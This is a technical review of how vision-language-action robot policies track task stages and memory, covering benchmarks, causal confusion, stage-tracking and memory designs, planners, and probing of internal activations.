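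They fine-tuned π0.5 without history on 14 of the tasks and ran each task 20 times. Success rates ranged from 0% to 50%, with a mean of 21.1%. In seven tasks, the robot had to choose among a few equally likely candidates. It succeeded in 33 of 140 runs, while random guessing with perfect execution would succeed in 35.3 on average. A policy that moves well but doesn't know which object to choose would be expected to perform at about this level.

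The comparison doesn't prove that π0.5 was guessing, because it may sometimes have chosen correctly and then failed to carry out the choice. In the earlier formula S = c · e, an execution rate e of 0.8 would imply that it chose correctly in about 29% of runs, slightly more than the 25% expected from guessing. Motor difficulty clearly affected some scores. Two of the 14 tasks involve no hidden information and only require the robot to intercept a moving ball, and π0.5 scored 40% on one and 5% on the other.

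Lei, Song and colleagues (2026), in *RoboMemArena*, built longer tasks, which average 1,076 steps. They judge that 104 of the 151 subtasks require information from earlier in the run. The benchmark checks each task at several stages instead of only at the end. If c_k is 1 when check k passes and 0 otherwise, a task with K checks has two scores:

full success = c₁ · c₂ · … · c_K

stages completed = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_K)/K.

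The table gives the results for π0.5 without memory, as Liu and colleagues report them.

| Category | Tasks | What the robot must remember | Full success | Stages completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 4 | Which objects it has moved between identical containers | 20.0% | 42.8% |
| Occlusion | 11 | What it put in a drawer or cabinet that is now closed | 12.7% | 17.2% |
| Counting | 7 | How often it has done something, such as pouring | 14.3% | 50.9% |
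| Sequence | 4 | The result of an earlier step, such as which container it used | 60.0% | 71.6% |
| All | 26 | | 21.5% | 38.7% |

In the counting tasks, π0.5 passed half of the checks but rarely completed the whole task. Perhaps it could pour but not keep count, although a failed grasp late in the run would produce the same scores. The 60% score on sequence tasks is surprisingly high for a policy without memory. Some of these scenes may contain visible clues, or so few containers that a guess is often right.

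Benchmarks also differ in how precisely the robot has to remember what it saw. *MomentMem* (2026) introduces VMBench, a set of nine tasks that depend on visual details too fine to capture easily in a written note. The details are visible only briefly, and in some tasks the robot has to reveal them itself, for example by opening drawers.

### Mistakes when the stage is visible

Policies also lose their place when the instruction and the image together show what to do next. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* tests this with a fast-food order in BeTTER, the benchmark that also includes the coffee-making test. During training, the robot packed a burger and then either fries or a drink. In the test, it had to pack fries and then a drink, a combination it had never practised.

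| Policy | Burger, then fries | Burger, then drink | Fries, then drink (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 60% | 45% | 5% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 75% | 40% | 15% |
| Being-H0.5 | 65% | 40% | 0% |

The policies tended to reach for the burger first, probably because every demonstration began with it. The instruction therefore didn't help predict the first movement in training, and a policy could ignore it at that point without increasing its training error. Aliasing can't explain this behavior, because the new instruction distinguishes the task from the two familiar ones.

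Motor difficulty may account for part of the drop. The policies had packed fries only after the burger was gone, and they completed the familiar sequence with the drink in fewer than half of runs. Still, they completed both familiar sequences far more often than the new one.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar problem in LIBERO-PRO. The policy could put a bowl on the stove when told to, and it could turn on the stove when told to. When a single instruction combined both tasks in that order, it consistently failed and repeated fragments of familiar movements. A policy without memory could in principle do this task, since the image shows whether the bowl is on the stove. Zhou and colleagues don't give a success rate, so we can't tell from this result how common the failure is.

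Another BeTTER test changes the number of burgers on the table at the start. In training, the table always held two burgers, and the robot packed one of them before the fries. In the test, the table held only one. The policies went straight for the fries, as if they had already packed a burger. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

The same team trained π0.5 on a real arm to put a lemon and then a mangosteen in a basket. If the mangosteen was missing, the robot packed the lemon and then closed its gripper where the mangosteen usually lay. If the lemon was already in the basket, the robot often froze and left the mangosteen on the table.

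According to the team, the policy froze because the image looked like the middle of the task while the arm's resting position matched the beginning. This is plausible, but the policy had also learned a shorter task in which it packed only the lemon, so it may have stopped because the lemon in the basket matched the end of that task.

### Mistaking an effect for a cause

The one-burger mistake is an example of causal confusion, which de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) described in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. In their example, a network learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict the driver's braking well from the light, but then it won't brake for a pedestrian, because the light is off until someone brakes. If the dashboard were covered, the network would have to learn from the road.

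This happens because the demonstrator's previous action affects both what the camera records now and what the demonstrator is likely to do next. Some details in the image therefore predict the next action without causing it. Predictions based on these details work on recorded demonstrations, including ones the network hasn't trained on, but they can fail once the policy's own actions determine what the camera records.

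In the fast-food task, one burger was left on the table because the demonstrator had packed the other. The demonstrator then moved on to the fries because the first step was complete, but the policies apparently learned to move on when they saw a single burger on the table. If the camera shows the container, a policy could avoid this mistake without memory by checking whether the container holds a burger.

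Giving a policy more history can make causal confusion worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that compared two networks in a driving simulation, one of which also received the car's past positions. That network predicted the recorded driving better, but it drove about half as far as the other and averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38. In their own experiments with the video game Pong, displaying the previous action on the screen also improved the policy's predictions but lowered its score when it played.

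*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) examines a common form of this, in which a policy learns to repeat its previous action. The student's BEHAVIOR team had a similar problem when their policy learned to use joint readings to continue whatever motion was under way. This gave low errors on recorded data, but when the policy controlled the robot, it mostly jittered in place because it had never learned to start moving. The team fixed this by hiding the joint readings in a large share of the training examples, initially 60%. An input that could help a policy distinguish two similar-looking stages can also give it a shortcut.

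### Skipping, repeating, wrong order and early stopping

Aliasing can contribute to all four of these errors, but each can also occur when the stage is plainly visible.

| Error | When aliasing can explain it | What else can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping a step | The scene looks the same before and after the step, as when a closed drawer hides the object | A misleading cue, such as the single burger |
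| Repeating a step | Each repetition ends in the same picture, or the finished object is out of view | A failed attempt that the policy tries again |
| Wrong order | Two stages look the same but need different next steps | A habit from the demonstrations, such as always starting with the burger |
| Early stopping | The unfinished scene looks like the finished one | Conflicting inputs, or a robot that is physically stuck |

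Repetition is the error that aliasing explains most directly. *Recursive Belief Vision Language Action Models* (Bagaria, Sebastian and Patel, 2026) describes policies that put an object away and then, once it was out of view, tried to pick up a similar one. In the paper's tests, π0 succeeded in 55% of runs with one object but 25% with two, and GR00T N1's success rate fell from 52.5% to 20%.

Most of that drop could occur without a memory problem. A policy that handles one object 55% of the time should handle two in a row about 30% of the time (0.55²), even if it never loses its place. The corresponding figure for GR00T N1 is 28%. Both policies did slightly worse than these estimates, but with 40 trials per task, the difference could be due to chance.

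Counting is a clearer case. Liu and colleagues tested a real robot on lifting a red block three times and then stopping. The block returns to the same spot after each lift, so a policy without memory has the same chance r of lifting it again every time. Its chance of stopping after exactly three lifts is therefore r³(1 − r), which is at most about 10.5%, when r = 3/4.

Even that is optimistic, because the policy has to stay stopped. If it has a 90% chance of staying still at each call, it has a 35% chance of staying still for ten calls in a row. X-VLA succeeded in 1 of 25 trials and often lifted the block too many times. In one recorded failure, it also touched the block repeatedly without lifting it properly, so poor grasping may have caused some of the failures.

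Aliasing is a weaker explanation for many ordering errors. The household robot that filled both hands before opening a cabinet could presumably see from its cameras that the door was closed. To test whether aliasing is the cause, an experimenter could add a light that changes colour after each completed step, in both the demonstrations and the test. The errors should largely disappear if aliasing caused them. A robot that still filled both hands first would be failing for some reason other than missing information.

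## Ways to tell a policy which stage it is in

Several teams have built software to help a policy identify which stage of a task it is in. Some add a signal for the current stage to the policy's input. Others store part of the run's history so the policy can infer the stage, or use a planner to name the next subtask in words.

### A stage number in the instruction

TaskAnchor, from Liu and colleagues, adds a small network of about 27 million parameters to an existing model such as π0.5 or X-VLA. It runs before every action chunk:

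1. The network takes the features of the current image and a store of earlier ones. The store keeps 16 feature vectors for each past image from the main camera, where π0.5 uses 256 for a current image.
2. It condenses the store into a small temporary network g. Starting from learned weights ω, it takes one training step, ω̂ = ω − η∇L(ω), where L measures how badly g reproduces the stored features and η is the step size.
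3. It passes the current features X through this temporary network, which adds information from the history, and then discards the temporary weights.
4. It outputs a stage number p between 0 and 1 and a correction ΔX.
5. Software writes p as a decimal in front of the instruction, and the policy receives that text along with the corrected features X + ΔX.

To train a stage predictor, developers divide each demonstration into M milestones and label milestone m, counting from 0, with the number m/M. A task with ten milestones therefore runs from 0.0 to 0.9, and two "press button" milestones in the same task have different numbers. The policy receives the correct number during training and the predicted number during a run.

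TaskAnchor raised average success on the five RMBench tasks that depend on one earlier observation from 14% to 79% for π0.5 and from 12% to 70% for X-VLA. These figures come from a separate model for each task. A single π0.5 model for all five reached 70%. On RoboMemArena, the share of stages π0.5 completed rose from 38.7% to 74.2%, and the share of whole tasks from 21.5% to 50.0%. Counting and occlusion tasks improved the most. On a real robot, X-VLA succeeded in 5 of 75 trials without TaskAnchor and in all 75 with it. TaskAnchor added about 2 milliseconds of computation per chunk.

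The stage number and the image correction provide different information. The joint π0.5 model succeeded in 31% of RMBench runs with only the number and 20% with only the correction. When the robot had to put a block back where it came from, the model succeeded 14% of the time with either one alone and 100% with both. The number can indicate when to return the block, but the information about where it was has to come from the correction.

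Liu and colleagues also changed the number by hand. In one scene the robot had to close the bottom drawer, and the correct number was 0.40. When they changed it to 0.30 or 0.50 and kept the same image and instruction, the robot opened a drawer instead. The policy therefore uses the number, at least in that scene, and an error of one stage is enough to reverse its action.

### A stage counter with voting rules

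*Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025) describes a simpler tracker in the policy that won the 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge. The policy is built on π0.5 but has no text input. Instead, each of the 50 tasks has a learned code of 2,048 numbers, and the software supplies the code for the current task.

Rasouli and colleagues saw task confusion in recordings of this policy, such as the robot putting the chicken on the shoe rack. The policy received a task code instead of an instruction, so these errors show that its behaviour didn't depend correctly on the code, but they are not evidence about language. Larchenko and colleagues also saw the robot occasionally drive to a location that belonged to another task, and they suspect that tasks with similar images interfere with each other.

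The tracker divides each task into 5 to 15 stages, and a linear classifier predicts the stage from the current images and the task code. It is about 99% accurate on the training data but noisy during runs. In a task with a radio, it sometimes predicted stage 9, where the robot puts the radio back, while the robot was still picking it up. The software therefore stores a current stage and changes it only under these rules:

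- If at least two of the last three predictions name the next stage, it moves forward by one.
- If all three name the stage after that, it also moves forward by one.
- If all three name the previous stage, it moves back by one.

The policy receives the stored stage as an extra input. The classifier still can't distinguish two stages that look the same, but a tracker in stage 2 can't jump to stage 9. The rules help less when the two stages are consecutive. If the classifier is equally likely to predict either one, there is a 3(1/2)³ + (1/2)³ = 1/2 probability that at least two of three independent predictions will be the next stage, so the tracker would soon advance whether or not the robot had finished the current one.

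The team didn't test the policy without the tracker, so the tracker's contribution is unknown. When they labelled failures on 15 of the tasks, order errors, which included finishing too early, were the second most common kind after clumsy handling.

The stages also matched the actual steps of the tasks poorly. They were made by dividing each demonstration into equal lengths. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) later compared stages made this way with annotations of the actual steps. On average, only half of the frames in a stage belonged to its most common step, and the boundaries between stages were no closer to real changes of step than random boundaries. The team's new policy uses stages built from the annotations. It scored 0.371 on the original 50 tasks, up from 0.260, but the team also trained it for longer, added 50 tasks and fixed bugs, so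 the better stages may explain little of the gain.

### Recalling a frame or keeping a running state

Some memory designs need no stage labels. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Divide-and-Remember*, ask what such a memory should keep. If h is the full history, m the memory, o the current observation and a the correct action, then

I(a; h | o) = I(a; m | o) + I(a; h | o, m).

The left side is all the information the history adds about the action. The first term on the right is the part the memory keeps, and the second is the part it loses. A good memory can be very small. When the red block is above the pad, one bit determines whether to lower it or carry it away, and a second bit identifies the slot it came from.

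Yu and colleagues distinguish facts visible in a single past frame, such as how a gripper held a cube in a demonstration video, from facts about the running state of a process, such as how many times the robot has lifted a block.

RB-VLA, from Bagaria and colleagues, keeps a running state of 256 numbers. At each step, a small network combines the previous state with a summary of the last five frames. The model is trained to predict image features one and five steps ahead from the state, and to infer the movement between two successive states from the pair. Bagaria and colleagues argue that stage labels are specific to one task, while the physics of handling objects carries over between tasks.

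In a task with two objects, one of which is hidden after placement, a version of RB-VLA that didn't pass the state to the controller succeeded in 32.5% of runs. Passing on a simplified state raised this to 57.5%, and the full design reached 77.5%. RB-VLA also beat π0 with a single object, 82.5% to 55%, so better progress tracking can't explain its whole lead. But adding the second object lowered RB-VLA's success rate by only 5 percentage points, compared with 30 for π0.

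Divide-and-Remember stores pieces of past images. It typically starts with 512 pieces from 32 frames spread over the run. A small selector takes groups of 128 pieces and keeps 64 from each. It then merges the reduced groups in pairs and selects again until 64 pieces remain in total. The selector learns only from errors in the predicted actions. In one run, 35 of the final 64 pieces came from a demonstration video at the start, including the grasp that the robot had to copy more than 300 steps later.

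Yu and colleagues compared the designs on RoboMME, a benchmark of 16 memory tasks. They rebuilt RB-VLA and HAMLET on π0.5 and gave every method the same memory budget. HAMLET compresses each moment into a few learned vectors. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Tasks | Fact to remember | HAMLET | RB-VLA | Divide-and-Remember |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a movement | Past frame | 24.8 | 22.6 | 47.5 |
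| Short video | Past frame | 24.5 | 26.4 | 28.9 |
| Long video | Past frame | 24.8 | 24.3 | 31.7 |
| Acting at the right time | Running state | 39.3 | 10.7 | 31.3 |
| Changing scene | Running state | 24.8 | 24.9 | 23.8 |
| Distinct events | Running state | 59.9 | 50.9 | 58.2 |

Stored image pieces did best on facts from a past frame, and compressed memories were competitive on running states, but the pattern wasn't consistent. RB-VLA did badly on the one timing task. In the movement group, it scored 86% on swinging an object a set number of times but almost always failed to follow a route. Across all tasks, Divide-and-Remember averaged 38.6%, HAMLET 32.2% and π0.5 without memory 17.9%.

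Storing more candidate pieces doesn't always help. When the selector had 1,024 to choose from instead of 512, success at copying movements fell from 47.5% to 36.2%, probably because the useful pieces were harder to find.

*EvoMem-VLA* (Na, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also stores what changed between frames. An encoder compresses the difference between two images 15 steps apart into one vector, and during training a decoder has to rebuild the later image's features from the earlier image and that vector. The policy receives these change vectors together with the first image and recent ones. It succeeded in 80.7% of runs on the nine RMBench tasks, compared with 52.3% without the change vectors. Replacing the vectors with the result of subtracting one image's features from the other's did no better than leaving them out (47.1%).

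On the four RMBench tasks that depend on several past observations, EvoMem-VLA also writes the next subtask before acting and keeps a list of the subtasks it has written. Without this step, success fell from 76.5% to 33.0%. Na and colleagues credit the subtask with guiding multi-stage execution. But the visual memory in this set-up covers only the first image and roughly the last 45 steps, so the list is the only record of the middle of a long run. Losing that record may explain more of the drop than losing the plan for the next step.

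EvoMem-VLA scored 82.0% on RoboMME, more than twice Divide-and-Remember's score, but the comparison is unfair because only EvoMem-VLA learned from the benchmark's subgoal labels. The test conditions also differed. A method that stores evenly spaced frames scored 44.5% in Na and colleagues' table and 27.9% in Yu and colleagues'.

### A planner that names the next subtask

π0.5 names its own subtasks, but it does so from the current images and the instruction, so the subtask text can't resolve aliasing.

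*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) studies systems with a separate planner. The planner, a vision-language model, looks at the scene and issues a short command, such as "put the banana in the bowl". The VLA policy carries it out for a while, and then the planner looks again. The team used Google's Gemini 2.5 models as planners and ran 1,000 simulated trials for each type of task. They also had a real robot put 15 pieces of fruit on plates of the matching colour.

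| System | Short tasks | Long tasks | Indirect instructions | Fruit placed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 69.6% | 25.3% | 50.9% | 3 of 15 |
| Basic planner | 69.6% | 40.6% | 66.5% | 9 of 15 |
| Best planner | 78.2% | 67.1% | 80.9% | 12 of 15 |

The best planner reasoned before answering and had notes from earlier runs. In simulation it also received data that a real robot wouldn't have, such as which objects were touching. The real robot worked without that data, so the planner's advantage doesn't depend entirely on it.

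The policy's response to commands mattered much more than the size of the planner, which made little difference. Fine-tuning a small policy on demonstrations from the test environment reduced its success on long tasks from 41.3% to 7.5%, but on short tasks only from 63.4% to 54.6%. Hu and colleagues think the policy had become less responsive to rewordings of an instruction. In a separate test on LIBERO scenes, fine-tuning π0.5 on one instruction reduced the combined system's success from 73.3% to 32.0%.

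Giving the planner a record of the current run had almost no effect. Everything in these tasks stays in view, so these tasks can't show whether a planner would keep track of which stage it is in when the image is ambiguous.

Commands given in sequence can also fail because completing one skill may not leave the robot in a position to carry out the next. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026) cites Rui and colleagues, who ran into this problem when they chained π0.5 skills on household tasks.

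### Missing information or missing structure

Liu and colleagues conclude that pretrained policies already have the skills for long tasks and that ambiguous input holds them back. Their results support the claim about ambiguous input. Ordinary π0.5 had 50 demonstrations of each RMBench task and still averaged 14%, while the joint TaskAnchor model learned from 250 demonstrations of the five tasks and reached 70%. But the skills may not have come from pretraining, because the team also adjusted parts of the policy itself after the first 5,000 of 35,000 training updates.

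The planner study gives cleaner evidence that the policy has the skills, because all three systems in its main comparison used the same policy. Four of the five long tasks have two steps and one has three. If each step succeeded 69.6% of the time and moving between steps caused no further failures, the policy would complete about 45% of the long tasks. It completed 25.3% alone and 40.6% with the basic planner. The 45% figure is a rough estimate, because the steps in the long tasks may be harder than the short tasks.

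Ambiguous images can't explain that gap, because the table showed what remained to be done. The gap is consistent with a competing view, that policies lack a model of how a task's parts fit together. So is the fast-food test, in which policies that had packed burgers, fries and drinks could rarely pack fries and then a drink. A stage number wouldn't obviously help there, since nobody had demonstrated that order and it had no milestones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't extensively tested whether TaskAnchor generalizes to unseen tasks.

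Both views therefore seem right, but about different tasks. A policy needs information from the past when two moments look the same. If everything is visible but the instruction combines familiar parts in a new way, the policy needs something that can break the instruction into those parts, which so far has mostly been a separate planner.

In some tasks the skill is missing too. The 2026 BEHAVIOR team let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra take over from their policy for short recoveries and then hand back control. On two tasks that involve attaching parts, all eight attempts scored zero because the policy still couldn't do the precise step. When Astra controlled the robot throughout, after practising on training versions of each task, it averaged 0.639 on 14 tasks, against 0.108 for the policy. The team had chosen tasks where the policy was weak, so the gap would be smaller on a typical task. An episode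 also took about 17 times longer than real time and cost tens of dollars.

### When the stage estimate is wrong

The designs differ in how much they depend on labels for known tasks and in how a mistaken estimate of the stage affects the rest of the run.

| Design | What it stores | What the policy receives | Stage labels in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaskAnchor | Compressed past images | Stage number and corrected image features | Yes |
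| 2025 BEHAVIOR winner | Current stage and up to three recent predictions | Learned codes for task and stage | Yes, from equal time slices |
| RB-VLA | 256 numbers | The same numbers | No |
| Divide-and-Remember | Pieces of past images | The 64 selected pieces | No |
| EvoMem-VLA | Images, changes and, for some tasks, written subtasks | All of these and the next subtask | For tasks with written subtasks |
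| Separate planner | Optional record of the run | A short command | Not for the planner |

TaskAnchor learns to predict its stage number by minimising squared error, which favours averages. If the history fits stages 0.2 and 0.8 equally well, the best prediction is 0.5, which may be a stage that doesn't fit the history. The BEHAVIOR winner's classifier avoids this by choosing among separate stages, but its voting rules don't cover every change of stage. If an object falls out of its container and the classifier correctly predicts a stage three steps back, no rule applies, so the tracker stays at the later stage.

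The winner's software also uses its stage estimate to correct failed grasps. If the gripper is closed at a stage where it was never closed in the demonstrations, the software opens it. This roughly doubled success on selected tasks where failed grasps were common. If the stage estimate is wrong, however, the rule could make the robot drop something it should be holding.

When a policy tracks its progress with written subtasks, an error can persist. EvoMem-VLA's list records what the policy set out to do without checking whether it succeeded, so a missed button press can stay on the list as if it had happened. Hu and colleagues tested a related error by corrupting the signal that indicates to their planner when a command is complete. Errors in 10% of checks did no harm. At higher rates, false reports of completion did far more damage than missed completions, probably because the planner moved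 on to the next command before the previous one was finished.

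## What a policy's internal activations encode and what they control

Before adding a stage tracker to a policy, a developer might check whether the policy's activations already encode the same information. Activations are the numbers that the network's layers compute while turning images and words into a movement. Researchers have found that they encode the requested object, the relations between objects and the progress of a run. Showing that the arm's movements depend on any of this information is much harder.

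### Fitting a probe to recorded runs

A VLA backbone divides its input into positions, each holding a piece of a word or a patch of an image. Each position has a list of numbers z, and each layer adds an update to these numbers. A linear probe computes φ(z) = w · z + b, a sum of these numbers weighted by learned weights w, plus a constant b.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, trained such probes on OpenVLA. They used the ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks, in which the robot moves a black bowl to a plate. Their procedure is typical:

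1. The team ran the policy until it had five successful runs of each task. At every step it saved the activations at 33 depths in the network, each a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. Software checked the simulator at the same step and labelled a set of statements as true or false. There were 224 statements about objects, such as on(bowl, plate), and 12 about the action, such as grasped(bowl) and should-move-towards(plate).
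3. For each depth, the team trained one probe on the object labels and another on the action labels. The policy's own weights stayed fixed.
4. The team tested the probes on complete runs that they had not trained on. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so a probe that had seen half of a run would find the other half easy.

Accuracy was above 90% in most layers for both kinds of statement. The team did not find the order it had expected, with object relations appearing in earlier layers and actions in later ones.

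These accuracies are easy to overrate. Lu and colleagues dropped statements that were true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of frames, but they didn't balance the rest. If a statement holds in 5% of frames, a probe that always answers "false" is right 95% of the time. All the runs were also successful, so the object the arm should move towards was the one it did move towards, and the image usually shows which one that is. A probe can therefore predict should-move-towards(plate) from the sight of a bowl in the gripper, whether or not the policy represents a subgoal. In runs where the arm goes to the wrong object, the correct subgoal and the actual movement would have different labels, so the two could be tested separately.

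Another common check is to shuffle the labels. A flexible probe can memorise arbitrary labels, and if it does as well on shuffled labels as on real ones, its score reflects the probe's flexibility more than what the policy encodes. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran this check on π0.5 in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, using probes of increasing size. Even the large probes did much better on real labels than on shuffled ones.

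### Three definitions

Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish three claims that people may have in mind when they say that a network represents something. Let ζ be the quantity of interest, for example the height of the object named in the instruction. The error of a probe φ on a dataset D of K examples is

R(φ; D) = (1/K) · Σₖ L(φ(zₖ), ζₖ),

where L measures how far a prediction is from the true value, for instance by the squared difference.

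A quantity is weakly decodable if a probe predicts it with low error on new examples of the kind the probe was trained on. Suppose every training instruction names a red mug. A probe that always tracks the red mug passes this test, although it has learned nothing about the instruction.

Strong decodability requires a change to the input. Let x′ be the input x after a deliberate change that affects ζ, such as replacing "red mug" with "blue bowl", and let ζ′ be the correct value for x′. The quantity is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, has a low error on the changed examples:

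R(φ; D′), with D′ = {(z(x′ₖ), ζ′ₖ)}.

A probe that always tracks the red mug fails here.

Steerability concerns the movements. The experimenter leaves the input alone and edits the activations so that the probe gives the value for the changed input:

ẑ = z + (ζ′ − ζ) · w / ‖w‖².

Because w · w = ‖w‖², this changes the probe's output by exactly ζ′ − ζ. The rest of the network then runs on the edited activations. If π(z) is the distribution of actions that follows from activations z, and d measures the difference between two such distributions, the steering error is

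R_S = (1/K) · Σₖ d(π(ẑₖ), π(z(x′ₖ))).

Steering error is low when an edit makes the robot act as it would if the input had really changed, and high when the edit only makes the arm fumble.

### Reading progress from π0.5

Bhardwaj and colleagues studied the fraction of a run that remains, τ = 1 − t/T, where t is the current step and T is the last one. They used a π0.5 model fine-tuned on VLABench, a simulated benchmark with ten tasks, such as putting a named fruit on a plate, and 500 demonstrations per task.

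A linear probe on the first layer of the language part of the backbone predicted τ with an R² of 0.95, meaning that its predictions accounted for 95% of the variation in τ. Progress is therefore clearly decodable by the first definition.

The team next changed the noun in the instruction, for example from "pear" to "apple", and kept the images and joint readings the same. A robot that has carried the pear halfway to the plate has made no progress on the apple, so the correct value goes back to about 1. The probe's output hardly changed, perhaps partly because a network has barely begun to combine words with images at the layer the team probed.

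A second probe, at layer 10, was also trained on examples with swapped nouns, each labeled 1 to mean that the whole task remained. Training pushed the probe's outputs for the original and swapped instructions apart, by a margin that grew as the run advanced. This probe stayed near 1 when the noun changed and followed progress under the original instruction, but its R² was only 0.33. The low R² comes partly from the layer, where progress is harder to read, and partly from the crude labels. When the team trained this kind of probe at every layer, the first five layers showed almost no sensitivity to the instruction. Sensitivity appeared at layers 5 and 6 and stayed roughly level until the last layer.

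Bhardwaj and colleagues count this as strong decodability. Their definition, read strictly, excludes it because the probe must handle changed instructions without being trained on them. Every swapped instruction also had the same label, so the probe could succeed by detecting that the named fruit is not the one the robot is moving. Detecting that mismatch would be useful for monitoring, but it would not measure progress on the new task. A harder test would use a scene in which the robot has already carried the apple halfway to the plate.

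The policy doesn't appear to act on the mismatch between the instruction and the scene. In ten runs of the fruit task, the team changed the fruit named in the instruction, and the robot went for the original fruit every time. So a probe can detect the mismatch in the network even when it doesn't affect the robot's movements.

The steering test also failed. The team edited the first layer to make the run appear a fifth further along. Probes on all the later layers gave the same readings as before, and the resulting actions did not resemble those the demonstrator took later in the run. The team acknowledges that this negative result is narrow. It covers five demonstrations and one size of edit, along the direction found by the first probe. That probe does not use the instruction, and the later layers may make little use of the direction it found.

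A policy trained with a progress signal can use it, as π0.5 did with TaskAnchor's stage number. But ordinary training does not reward a policy for using its own estimate of how much of the run remains.

### Task progress or a familiar scene

The labels in this study are times taken from successful demonstrations. In a normal run, elapsed time, the scene's appearance and the state of the task all change together, so a probe could be tracking any of them.

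Pure clock time is the least likely of these. π0.5 receives no clock, and when the team blurred or partly covered the images midway through a run, the predicted progress stalled while time went on. Bhardwaj and colleagues built a failure detector on this effect. The stall is imperfect evidence, because blurring an image changes the activations directly, whether or not the robot is stuck.

It is harder to tell whether the activations encode the task or only the scene. The team trained a control probe on raw observations instead of activations, using 50 runs of a task in which the robot adds a condiment to a dish. On 100 runs from outside the training distribution, the probe on activations reached an R² of 0.81, while the one on raw observations scored −2,628, with predictions far outside the range from 0 to 1. The network evidently makes progress much easier to read. But a linear model of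 raw input is a very weak baseline, since almost any vision network would turn pixels into more useful features. Progress could also be read from PaliGemma, the vision-language model inside π0.5, before it had seen any robot data, though less clearly than from the robot policies.

Probes transferred only partly between tasks. Those trained on a single task had a mean R² of about 0.05 on the other nine. The mean rose to about 0.37 with three training tasks and then levelled off. The best choice of eight training tasks reached 0.85, but some combinations scored below zero. Some of what the probes decode is probably shared across tasks, perhaps because most of these tasks begin with a reach and end with the arm over a destination, but much of the rest depends on the task.

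The most direct evidence is that the first probe's reading stayed the same when a noun in the instruction was swapped, which suggests that the probe measures how far a familiar scene has advanced. If someone asked a robot for soup and it put ketchup in the basket and closed the lid, a probe of this kind would probably indicate that the task was almost done.

### The new target is encoded while the arm takes the old one

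Jiang and colleagues examined the internal activations of the policies that kept fetching the usual object after the instruction named another. They used the same simulated and real scenes as their target replacement tests, with one instruction for each of the six objects. For π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, they averaged the activations over the words of the instruction and trained one probe to identify the named object and another to identify the scene. Both probes were almost perfectly accurate, before and after fine-tuning.

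This rules out the explanation that fine-tuning erases the object's name, but it doesn't show that the network has connected the word "milk" with the carton on the table. The activations at the word's position start out as a code for that word, so a probe could find the name there even if the rest of the network ignored it. The scene probe is more informative because each object name occurs in six of the ten LIBERO scenes. The name alone can't identify the scene, so information from the images must have reached the word positions.

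The team then tested whether the new name affects the movement. They applied each policy's output stage to its intermediate layers, as though the network ended there, and compared the predicted actions under different instructions while keeping the images, the robot's state and the random noise the same. In all four policies, a random sentence generally shifted the predictions most, the name of another visible object less, and the name of an absent object least.

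So the new name does affect how the model computes the movement. But the analysis measures only the size of the change, not its direction, so asking for the milk might change the predicted movement without bringing it closer to the milk. It also uses only one successful run per model.

Attention offers another view. Jiang and colleagues used it to estimate what share of the action expert's input comes from the instruction, the images and the robot's state. If e_ij is the total contribution of input position j to action position i, summed over all layers, the share is

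s_ij = ‖e_ij‖ / Σⱼ′ ‖e_ij′‖.

For π0.5, the instruction's share was 26–28% on LIBERO, 9.7% on the real robot and about 1.7% on RoboTwin. For GR00T N1.7, the shares were 18–23%, 13.5% and about 12%, respectively. In one π0.5 example, researchers changed the request from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but attention from the target's name stayed on the tomato sauce, and the robot grasped it.

The instruction can have a large influence even if its share is small, because one word is enough to select between two objects. The shares also don't consistently match behaviour. π0.5's instruction share was highest on LIBERO, but the policy still went for the usual object in most target replacement runs there.

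The most suggestive of these analyses compares π0.5 before and after fine-tuning. The team broke the instruction activations down into 12 components and measured how much of each component's variation the scene or the target explains on its own:

U_scene = R²(scene and target) − R²(target)

U_target = R²(scene and target) − R²(scene).

From layer 2 onward, fine-tuning raised the scene's share of the variation in activations and lowered the target's share in every component, though a probe could still recover the target's name. One might expect this from training data in which each scene has only one target. Jiang and colleagues do not claim that this shift causes the failures, and they did not edit the activations in any of their internal analyses to test whether it does.

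The probes in Act2Answer revealed a similar gap between what a policy encodes and what it does.

### How the words reach the movement

A more direct way to find out what a policy uses is to cut one of its internal connections and run the robot. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) blocked attention between chosen groups of positions. While a policy reads its input, the words and images can exchange information. When it then generates the action, the action positions draw on both. The study blocked these routes separately and together, with 200 runs per suite. The table gives success rates in percent.

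| Policy | Blocked route | Goal | Object | Spatial | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | None | 96.0 | 99.5 | 98.5 | 93.5 |
| π0.5 | From text to action | 96.5 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 39.0 |
| π0.5 | Between text and images | 11.5 | 71.5 | 77.0 | 0.0 |
| π0.5 | Both of these | 10.5 | 46.0 | 70.5 | 71.5 |
| π0.5 | From images to action | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA | None | 74.5 | 74.0 | 75.5 | 58.0 |
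| OpenVLA | From text to action | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA | Between text and images | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA | From images to action | 16.0 | 32.5 | 44.0 | 1.0 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that π0.5 relies mainly on the route from images to action, which limits the role of language. The LIBERO-Goal results suggest instead that the words change the activations at the image positions, and the action expert gets the task from there. π0.5 still reached 96.5% success when the action positions could not read any text. A policy can't do that on LIBERO-Goal without the instruction, so the instruction must have arrived by another route. Blocking the exchange between text and images reduced success to 11.5%, close to the 10% that a policy can reach without language.

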